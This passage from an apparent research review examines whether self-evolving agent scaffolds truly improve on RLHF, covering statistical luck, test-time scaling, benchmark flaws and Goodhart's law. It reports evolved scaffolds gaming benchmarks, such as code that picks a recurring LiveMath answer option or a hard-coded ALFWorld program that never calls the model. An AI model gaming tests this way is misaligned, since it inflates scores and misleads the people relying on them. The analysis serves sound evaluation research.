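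That is a large difference, but it comes from a single pair of runs on one geometry problem. The model trained on the problem it had to solve, so the result shows that weight updates helped it find a better answer, but doesn't show that it became better at geometry in general. The paper's other experiments don't separate the effect of weight updates from that of scaffold changes. In one, the system found formulas for picking Chinese stocks that earned a simulated excess return of 14.35% a year, compared with 7.89% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Both the weights and the scaffold changed during that search, and the larger model's figure comes from an earlier study.

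### A fair test against RLHF

A fair test would start both methods from the same model, one that has learned from example answers but hasn't been through RLHF. Otherwise, the evolving agent benefits from human preferences that the test doesn't count. The same problem arises with the model that edits the scaffold. *HarnessX* and Hugging Face both used versions of Claude Opus, whose own training included human feedback. Either the starting model has to write its own edits, or the RLHF method needs equal access to the stronger model, for instance to help label answers.

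The test would need four versions of the agent: the original, one with RLHF, one with an evolved scaffold, and one with both. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses a similar design for RL on automatic rewards. It alternates six RL steps with a round of GEPA, and also includes runs with RL alone and the original prompt.

Each method should get the same number of human hours, including work done before the search. As an illustration, people could use 300 hours to make 6,000 comparisons for RLHF, at three minutes each. For scaffold evolution, they could spend 225 hours writing 150 tasks with tests, at 90 minutes per task, and 75 hours writing 450 comments on the agent's work, at ten minutes per comment. An extra run in which the scaffold search uses only the 6,000 comparisons would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of richer feedback.

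A fair comparison requires equal computing budgets for scaffold evolution and feedback training, covering rollouts, edits, reward-model training and weight updates. The finished agents should also have the same computing budget for each task, because evolved scaffolds can use more compute when they run. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning both methods' settings, including the penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point.

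The final tasks should come from people who didn't contribute to either method's training data. Some should resemble the training tasks, and others should come from different fields or run in a different scaffold, to show how well the changes generalize. Automatic tests can measure whether the work is correct. Human raters who didn't give the original feedback should then compare the results without knowing which agent produced them.

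The comparison also needs enough ratings. If raters truly prefer one agent's work 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect the difference. A true preference of 55% would take nearly 800. *Align-Pro* based each of its win rates on 100 samples, too few to detect either difference reliably. Researchers should also repeat the training and the search several times, because either method can have a lucky run.

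Repeating the test with 30, 100 and 300 human hours would show whether the answer depends on the amount of feedback. Scaffold evolution might do better with little feedback, because a few good comments can produce a useful instruction. RLHF might overtake it once there are enough comparisons to train a reliable reward model.

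## How much of the reported gain survives a fair test

Researchers can test whether an evolved scaffold is better than the one it started from, even without a direct comparison with RLHF. A score can rise during a search because of luck, because the edits happen to suit the scored tasks, or because the new scaffold uses more computation on each task. Gains from luck disappear when researchers rerun the same agent, and gains from fitting the scored tasks disappear on different tasks. Extra computation does solve more tasks, but it costs money every time, and the starting scaffold might have used it just as well.

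### How luck inflates the best score

Suppose a search produces 80 agents that each truly solve 50% of tasks, and the evaluator tests each one on 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7 points. The highest of 80 independent scores lies about 2.4 standard errors above the true value on average, so the top-scoring agent will appear to solve about 67%. The search seems to have gained 17 points, although all the agents are equally good. If the researchers tested that agent again, its expected score would be 50%.

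This calculation assumes that all the results are independent, which overstates the error in a real search. Agents usually attempt the same fixed tasks, and some are easy for every agent or too hard for any. If every agent always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves another 20 and has an even chance on each of the last 10, the true score is still 50%, but luck affects only those 10 tasks. The standard error drops to about 3 points, and the best of the 80 agents scores about 57%. Running every agent four times in the original example would also halve the standard error, and the best score would be about 59%.

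Luck is too small to explain the largest gains. If 80 agents each had a 20% chance of solving any of 200 tasks, the best would score about 27% by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0%, and its scaffold also helped other models. But many later systems report gains of only a few points, and an agent's score can vary by that much between runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran each of their agents eight times, unchanged, on benchmarks of 89 and 97 tasks. The standard deviation of an agent's score across runs was between 1.7 and 4.8 points. *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) points out that many systems report their highest pass rate over many rounds, so their reported gains include the luck of the best round.

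### Equal budgets and unseen tasks

Test-time scaling improves results by using more computation on each task, for example by making several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a test can identify a success, then $K$ independent attempts solve the task with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.5$, five attempts have a 97% chance of solving the task. Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the benefit is smaller, but getting it requires no change to the scaffold.

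An evolutionary search also makes many attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether revising the scaffold adds anything beyond the benefit of those attempts. The study gave every method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. All methods started with the same scaffold, which had only a shell tool. For scaffold evolution, the study used the system from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, without the component that looks for existing scaffolds suited to the benchmark.

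The table shows averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the first results column, the methods had no access to the benchmark's tests and relied on the model's own judgement. In the second, they received the test results after each attempt, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, any of five attempts |
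|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One evolving scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate evolving scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test results, evolving a shared scaffold slightly lowered the average score and cut GPT-5.4's from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, it solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the original scaffold. When the evolved scaffold got only one attempt per task, it solved 69.7%, so about 2 points of the gain came from the scaffold itself and the other 9 came from having five attempts.

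This comparison somewhat understates the value of evolution, because an evolved scaffold is reusable. Somebody who relies on five attempts has to make them again for every new task, and also needs a test that can identify the successful one. The search is done only once, but that is an advantage only if the scaffold helps with tasks outside the search.

The researchers split the benchmark into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the best scaffold and 34 held out for the final test. The average score on the held-out tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points.

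Wang, Zhu and colleagues see this as a sign of severe overfitting. But the earlier experiment had improved the scaffold by only about 2 points even on the tasks it was evolved on, so the search may have found little of value. With only 34 tasks and two runs, the test could also have missed a real gain of a few points, and the search ran for five rounds, half as many as in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. The study is good evidence that researchers should compare evolution with repeated attempts, but it can't show that evolved scaffolds never generalise.

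The paper doesn't dismiss the method, and suggests that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a scaffold to improve because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. It therefore also tests the method on long games, in which an agent has to discover unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which scores how efficiently an agent plays compared with people, the agent could revise its scaffold separately for each game. The baseline kept the scaffold fixed and had the same budget of 2,000 game actions.

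| Model | Fixed scaffold | Agent may revise its memory | Agent may revise the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

The starting scaffold was already strong, so these gains come from more than adding standard features. The agents wrote their own tools for comparing successive screens and tracking routes. The improvement was smaller on five other games from the EdgeBench benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.8 went from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8. In all these games, the scaffold adapted to the game it was scored on, which is a legitimate goal for a player but doesn't show that the adapted scaffold would help with any other game.

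### Separating a gain into its sources

A held-out test shows whether a gain carries over, but not where it came from. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide each gain into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder. They do this by building two additional scaffolds:

1. They give the starting scaffold as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If the evolved scaffold makes ten times as many model calls, for instance, the starting scaffold might make ten attempts and take a majority vote.
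2. They remove any shortcuts from the evolved scaffold. An AI agent searches the code and prompts for rules that exploit a quirk of the benchmark, and disables them with the smallest possible change. A person reviews both this step and the choice of computing budget.

Let $s_0$ be the score of the starting scaffold and $s_0^{+}$ its score with the additional computation. Let $s_1$ be the score of the evolved scaffold and $s_1^{-}$ its score without the shortcuts. Then

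$$s_1 - s_0 = \underbrace{(s_1 - s_1^{-})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(s_0^{+} - s_0)}_{\text{test-time scaling}} + \underbrace{(s_1^{-} - s_0^{+})}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

In one run on SWE-bench Verified, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 13 more of the 48 tasks used in the search with the evolved scaffold, a gain of 27.1 points. The scaffold warned the agent whenever its patch was longer than the successful patches in the search. Disabling that rule reduced the gain by three tasks (23%). The evolved scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls, and giving the starting scaffold a similar amount of extra computation accounted for another three tasks (23%). The remaining seven (54%) came from other changes, such as telling the agent when an edit had failed to modify a file.

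The researchers applied this method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system. They used Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a written guide for the agent. In 21 combinations, the gain on the search tasks was statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of these gains and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32%. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from the published results, are very different:

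| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to one question) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall 54% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since ALFWorld and LiveMath supplied 13 of the 21 results. Both contain obvious shortcuts. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions include an option saying that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result can be proven. Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer. All three systems found this pattern: Meta-Harness wrote code that picks the option without calling the model, and the other two added instructions to favour it.

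A standard held-out test misses this problem, because the same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions. With the evolved scaffold, the smallest model got all 53 right but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). On ALFWorld, Meta-Harness gave the same model a 503-line program that contained a list of likely places for each object and never called the model. The program completed every search task and 93.3% of the held-out ones. Ding and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the edits, already knew the benchmark. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on the purpose, because the program would suit someone who wanted to automate exactly that simulation, but its score doesn't measure a model's ability to plan. An audit might find similar rules behind the large ALFWorld gain in *HarnessX*.

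The remaining gain is an upper limit on real improvement, because the audit can miss shortcuts. It may also include luck, since the search chose the highest scorer from many candidates. Even on SWE-bench Verified, where the figure was 90%, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks in two of the five combinations, although the audit had found no overfitting or extra computation.

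Holding back a second set of tasks for choosing the final scaffold helps somewhat. It raised the held-out score in 10 of the 16 Meta-Harness runs and lowered it in the other 6. The average improvement was about 8 points on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.8 points on LiveMath, where the second set contained the same shortcut.

### Where the gains are larger

The most favourable results come from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*. They asked nine models to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash over up to 20 rounds. Each model could test its edits on 160 tasks, and the researchers then scored the final scaffold on 448 others. All nine models improved the held-out score, by between 6.2 and 16.6 points:

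| Scaffold | Web search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Evolved by Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Combination of hand-built scaffolds | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Luck on the scored tasks can't explain a gain of this size on 448 new tasks. But most of the gain came simply from GPT-5.6 Sol adding tools for searching the web and reading pages. The starting scaffold again had only a shell tool for doing the work. Web search tasks make up two-fifths of the overall score and account for about 13 of the 16.6 points gained. On office work, where it was less obvious what the starting scaffold lacked, the best evolved scaffold gained 3.3 points.

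This helps explain why *Evo-Bench* found gains while the result on Terminal-Bench was flat. Both studies started with a shell, which is nearly all an agent needs for command-line tasks, but an agent without good search tools is badly handicapped on the web. *Evo-Bench* also chose tasks that favoured evolution. Huang and colleagues ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 scaffolds and preferred those on which the better scaffolds did better. That makes sense for comparing models as scaffold engineers, but it makes the gains larger than one should expect on ordinary tasks. They also ran each search only once and did not compare the evolved scaffolds with the starting scaffold given more computation.

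Many searches reached their best versions early, and further edits often made them worse. Most models stopped before the 20 rounds were up. This early plateau isn't a fixed limit, because more time helped the two models tested with different budgets. The best result cost over $500 for GPT-5.6 Sol's own model calls, while GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points for less than $40.

Huang and colleagues also describe the evolved scaffolds as transferable between models, but their experiment seems to have repeated the search for each new model instead of moving a finished scaffold. It shows that the search can work with different models. With GLM-5.2 doing the tasks, one search raised the overall score from 38.0 to 48.4. Another raised it to 42.7 but lowered the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

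An agent can improve on average and still lose tasks that it could solve before. Wang, Wang and colleagues evolved 16 agents with GPT-5.4, using four methods, two scaffolds and two benchmarks. Over eight runs per task, the average success rate rose for 11 agents and fell for five, with changes between −2.2 and +6.6 points. Each agent solved some tasks that its starting version had never solved in eight runs, and lost some that its starting version had solved. One agent gained 5.2 points on average while losing ten tasks completely.

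On the held-out part of each benchmark, the success rate rose in 10 of the 16 cases. Methods that mainly engineer the agent raised it in seven of eight cases, while methods that turn feedback into written lessons raised it in only three. Of the 11 agents with a higher overall success rate, eight cost more per attempt than before. A higher cost per attempt can still be worthwhile. On a set of banking tasks, one evolved agent given four attempts per task solved more tasks at least once than the original did with eight, and cost less overall.

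### Stricter checks on each edit

If a search often keeps edits that don't help, better checks are an obvious remedy. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses test tasks to suit each edit. For example, it tests a change to how the agent queries a database mostly on tasks that need such queries, plus a few that might reveal damage elsewhere. The system runs the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks and compares what the agent did. It accepts an edit only if the intended behaviour has improved without visible harm and the improvement shows up again on a second, mostly new set of tasks.

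In 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark, the new system's final held-out score was never lower than its starting score. In five, the two were the same because the system had rejected every edit and returned the original. The average gains for the three scaffolds were 5.7, 3.1 and 4.2 points, which the abstract reports as 7.6% to 13.6% relative to the starting scores. Two earlier systems, Self-Harness and Meta-Harness, ended below the starting score in half of their 24 combinations, even though Self-Harness could use up to 4,800 attempts. The new system had a total budget of 200 units for both task attempts and the model's diagnostic sessions. Xu and colleagues think that checks based on the average score let lucky edits and unnoticed damage accumulate over many rounds.

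A version that chose tasks in the same way but accepted any edit that raised the score gained 5 points on retail tasks and nothing on banking or database tasks. The full system gained 10 points on retail, 4.5 on banking and 8.3 on database tasks. The test sets are small, and the 4.5 points on banking were three tasks out of 67, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than it appears in the table of results.

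Another approach leaves the decision to a statistical test. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity*, a language model proposes each edit, but ordinary code decides whether it worked. The code reruns attempts that failed because of a technical fault and checks that the agent actually used the new feature. It then compares the two scaffolds task by task. If $d_i$ is the change in success rate on task $i$, a standard version of the test calculates

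$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sigma_d / \sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average change, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is the number of tasks. The edit has to reach about $z = 2$. With 100 tasks, an edit that gains 10 tasks and loses 4 has a $z$ of 1.6 and fails. One that gains 12 and loses 3 has a $z$ of 2.4 and passes.

Even this test can't by itself keep useless edits out of a long search. If 80 useless edits each face a threshold of 1.96, about two will pass by luck. The system therefore also keeps a sealed set of tasks, which it scores once, after the search has ended. *HarnessBank* (2026), a later version of the same work, reports significant gains on the sealed tasks of six benchmarks, 65% to 148% as large as the gains on the training tasks. The paper acknowledges that these percentages are unreliable when the training gain was small. The significant gains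 on the sealed tasks are stronger evidence, and they show that evolved scaffolds can generalise, at least with the mid-sized model tested.

*HarnessEvolve* (2026) adds a check for copied answers. A separate language model reviews each edit and rejects it if the edit contains failed questions with their solutions, or too many new examples. This should stop plain memorisation, but it might not catch the LiveMath shortcut, which is a general rule and doesn't include any particular question. Sealed tasks from the same source wouldn't catch the shortcut either, so someone still has to read the edits or test the agent on a different benchmark.

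### Whether gains accumulate

Advocates of self-improving agents hope that each round of improvement makes the next one easier, or at least that the gains add up. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested the weaker hope in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* They optimised an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, tested it on those tasks plus 10 new ones, and then optimised it again on all 22. The agent used GPT-5.5 throughout, and each optimisation method had 200 attempts per phase.

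| Method | 12 original tasks | All 22, before the second phase | All 22, after the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase, and much of the new text was lessons about individual tasks. That fits its poor result on the larger set. Meta-Harness made general repairs that carried over well, but its second phase made the agent worse. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, and it was the only method whose gains carried over and that improved further.

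The researchers work for RELAI, the company behind the winning method, and the experiment is small. Each agent made two attempts per task, or 44 attempts on the full set. GEPA fell below the starting agent by one successful attempt, and RELAI-VCL's further improvement in the second phase was only two successful attempts. The contents of GEPA's prompt are better evidence of overfitting than its score is. Rejecting edits that break earlier successes is sensible, and *DarwinX* uses a similar rule, but this study can't establish that doing so makes gains accumulate.

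Accumulating gains also depends on choosing the right agents to build on. Wang, Wang and colleagues took four groups of existing agents and produced new versions of each in the same way. In every group, the agent with the highest score was not the one whose descendants improved most, which agrees with the reasoning behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones, but it finds no proof yet of improvement that reliably speeds up.

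### Flaws in the benchmarks

All these comparisons depend on the benchmark scoring tasks correctly. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, because some depended on outside software that had changed, some allowed too few computing resources, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reported that evolving the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0% on the older version. On version 2.1, Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured about 75% for the same model with the same starting scaffold, before any evolution. Other settings may have differed too, but the repairs could account for a rise of about 5 points, compared with the reported gain of 7.3.

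SWE-bench Verified has deeper problems, despite the human screening in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 of the 500 tasks, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, has rated the benchmark as flawed since September 2026.

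If a model remembers a fix from its training data, that helps it with both the starting scaffold and the evolved one, so the difference between the two scores is more trustworthy than either score. Still, a better scaffold may help the model use what it remembers. Comparisons between different models are less reliable because one may have seen more of the answers.

The faulty tests matter most near the top of the scale. The audit's figures imply at least 82 tasks with such tests. An agent that failed all of these but solved every other task would score 83.6%, so scores near that level may depend partly on guessing or remembering details that the bug report doesn't mention. The evolved Monet agent from *DarwinX* scored 84.2%, so its small lead over the reference scaffold is hard to interpret. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores were all well below that level. Faulty tests could have distorted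 its search on some tasks, but they are unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points, and its improvement on Polyglot doesn't depend on SWE-bench's tests.

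## Why selection on a score favours exploits

A flaw in an evaluator does more damage in a search than in a single test. Testing one agent on a faulty benchmark gives a slightly wrong score. A search tests dozens of agents and builds on those with the highest scores, so it favours any agent that benefits from the flaw. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975.

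### Real value plus error

The measured gain from an edit has three parts:

$$S = V + X + \varepsilon .$$

Here $V$ is the real improvement, $\varepsilon$ is luck and $X$ is the error from flaws in the evaluator. Averaging over enough reruns removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $S = V + X$. It doesn't reduce $X$, because a test that accepts a broken patch once will accept the same patch every time.

In the mildest case, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this case. If both parts average zero, the expected real improvement behind a measured gain $s$ is

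$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)} .$$

Suppose the real improvement varies between edits with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the evaluator's error with a standard deviation of 3. On average, 36/45 of any measured gain, or 80%, is then real. The best of 10 edits has a measured gain of about 10.3 points, of which 8.3 are real. The best of 80 has a measured gain of 16.3, of which 13.0 are real. Selecting from more edits raises both the real gain and the error, but most of the increase is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this outcome benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. The real value of the top candidates keeps rising, although the score gets worse at ranking them.

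Evaluator flaws often produce a different pattern, in which most edits gain nothing from the flaw and a few gain a great deal. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If errors are heavy-tailed and real improvements are not, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that in the limit, selection then achieves nothing:

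$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V] .$$

The candidates that pass an extremely high threshold $t$ are no better on average than candidates picked at random. The proof assumes that real value and error are independent and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than real value. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, the same selection can raise real value without limit, provided real value has no upper bound.

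*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) turns this into a rough rule for how selective a search can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and the real goal, selecting a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. Even at a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is about 14%. Picking the best of 80 candidates means selecting the top 1.25%, which by this rule needs a correlation of about 0.9999. With normally distributed errors, a search can be far more selective.

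It is also optimistic to assume that the score's error is independent of real value. An agent that hard-codes the expected output gets a high score without doing the work, so its error is large and its real value is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a similar case, in which the largest errors tend to occur where real value is lowest. As selection becomes stricter, the expected real value falls towards its minimum, which is worse than picking at random. When value and error depend on each other, light tails don't guarantee safety either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is wrong only for middling candidates, and strict selection ends up choosing them.

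### How one exploit takes over a search

Suppose that each edit has a 2% chance of finding an exploit, meaning a way to raise the score without doing the job better. The chance that 80 edits find at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{80} \approx 0.80 .$$

Suppose also that the exploit adds 30 points to the score and nothing to real ability, that real improvements again have a standard deviation of 6 points, and that there are no other errors. The table shows the average result of choosing the top scorer. These figures are illustrative.

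| Edits tested | Chance of at least one exploit | Measured gain | Real gain | Real gain if the exploit didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| 80 | 80% | 29 | 5 | 15 |
| 800 | nearly 100% | 40 | 10 | 19 |

Going from 10 edits to 80 more than doubles the measured gain but lowers the real one. With 80 edits, the winning agent usually has the exploit, and its real ability is close to that of an agent with a random edit. The real gain recovers at 800 edits because about 16 agents have the exploit, and the search picks the best of them.

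This recovery depends on the exploit having a fixed size. If the search keeps finding larger exploits, selection favours the agent with the largest one. If an exploit earns full marks, every agent that has it scores 100%, so the score can't be used to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

Inheritance makes the problem worse, because an agent's descendants keep its exploit unless an edit removes it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that scores 70% gets over three times the selection weight of one that scores 40%, if both have the same number of working children. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search meaningless. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent inspect each program that passes evaluation. Programs that seem to exploit the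 evaluator can't become parents.

Some safeguards against luck don't work against exploits, and may even protect them. Rerunning the test doesn't expose an exploit, because the exploit works every time. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by its descendants' scores, but the descendants inherit the exploit and score well too. A rule that rejects edits that break earlier successes, like the one in *DarwinX*, can reject an edit that removes an exploit, because the score on the exploited tasks would fall.

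### Evidence from overoptimisation experiments

The clearest early measurements come from the reward models used in RLHF. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure "true" quality cheaply. They had it pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

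With both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell while the score kept climbing. For best-of-n, a simple formula described the result:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}} .$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The researchers chose the formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with an experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality fell less.

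If the score's errors were independent and normally distributed, true quality would keep rising with the score rather than fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Edited scaffolds could cause a similar problem, because people write benchmark tests with ordinary solutions in mind.

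Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the point beyond which stronger selection no longer improves the true reward. It also allows for cases where stronger selection always raises the true reward or lowers it from the start.

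Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. They prove that the expected real gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the allowed distance from the starting model, $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a particular prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit, and more data raises it only slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises it by about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The bound is for preference data, so it gives no direct limit for a search on automatic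 tests. But a fixed set of tests also contains a limited amount of information about what people want.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, examine what happens when an extremely capable optimiser pursues an objective that judges only outcomes and not the actions that produced them, as most benchmark tests do. Under their conditions, an agent that finds the best possible policy for such a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. An incompetent agent is safe in their analysis. If a coding agent managed an energy grid, for example, random changes to the code would cause only minor disruptions, and the agent could do serious harm only if it were very good at pursuing the wrong target. They also prove that limiting capability by the right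 amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. A search that tests 80 edits is very far from the perfect optimiser in their model, so the result is a warning about much stronger systems.

### The brakes in RLHF and scaffold search

RLHF usually includes a brake on optimisation. Training looks for a policy $\pi$, meaning a way of answering, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} .$$

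The first term is the average reward $r$. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and grows quickly if the new model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave. The constant $\beta$, unrelated to the one in the best-of-n formula, sets the strength of the penalty.

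The best policy under this objective gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an exploit earns 1 more unit of reward than every other answer, the odds of the exploit rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An exploit that the reference model used once in a million answers would then appear in about 2% of the new model's answers, and one that it used once in a hundred would appear in more than 99%. The penalty therefore mostly guards against behaviour that the reference model almost never showed.

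The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model that scores 10,000 points on one attempt in a thousand raises its average score by 10 points, even if it behaves like the reference model the other 999 times. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

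Their tests of two open reward models suggest that this extreme case is uncommon in practice, because the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of these models would overrate. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13, far more than normal selection would need for the same gain. The extreme case also can't occur when the reward has an upper limit, as benchmark scores do at 100%. But as the example with 80 edits shows, an exploit of limited size can still account for most of the gain.

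In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Scaffold search usually has no such penalty. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine choose parents using test results and the number of agents or children, with no term for distance from the starting agent. That distance would also be hard to define. The size of a code edit is a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, because deleting one line can disable a safety check, while rewriting a whole file may change nothing the agent does. A search could compare the agents' behaviour instead, but that would also penalise useful new tools, which are meant to change behaviour.

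Building on earlier winners also lets a search move further than a single round of selection would. If a search writes 80 edits to one agent and keeps the best, the KL distance is $\log 80 - 79/80$, or about 3.4. If it instead writes them in ten rounds of eight, editing the best agent from each round in the next, each round adds about 1.2, for a total of about 12. A single round would need more than 450,000 edits to reach the same distance. Real searches usually move less because they keep some weaker agents too. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL distance to compare different kinds of optimisation, so these numbers can't show that a scaffold search optimises harder than RLHF.

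Scaffold searches do have other brakes:

| Brake | RLHF | Scaffold search |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drift | Usually a KL penalty | Usually none |
| Limit on optimisation | Training steps or a KL budget | Number of edits and rounds |
| Correcting the scorer | New human comparisons can retrain the reward model | Someone has to repair or add tests |
| What stays fixed | The reference model, used for comparison | The weights of the model that runs the agent |

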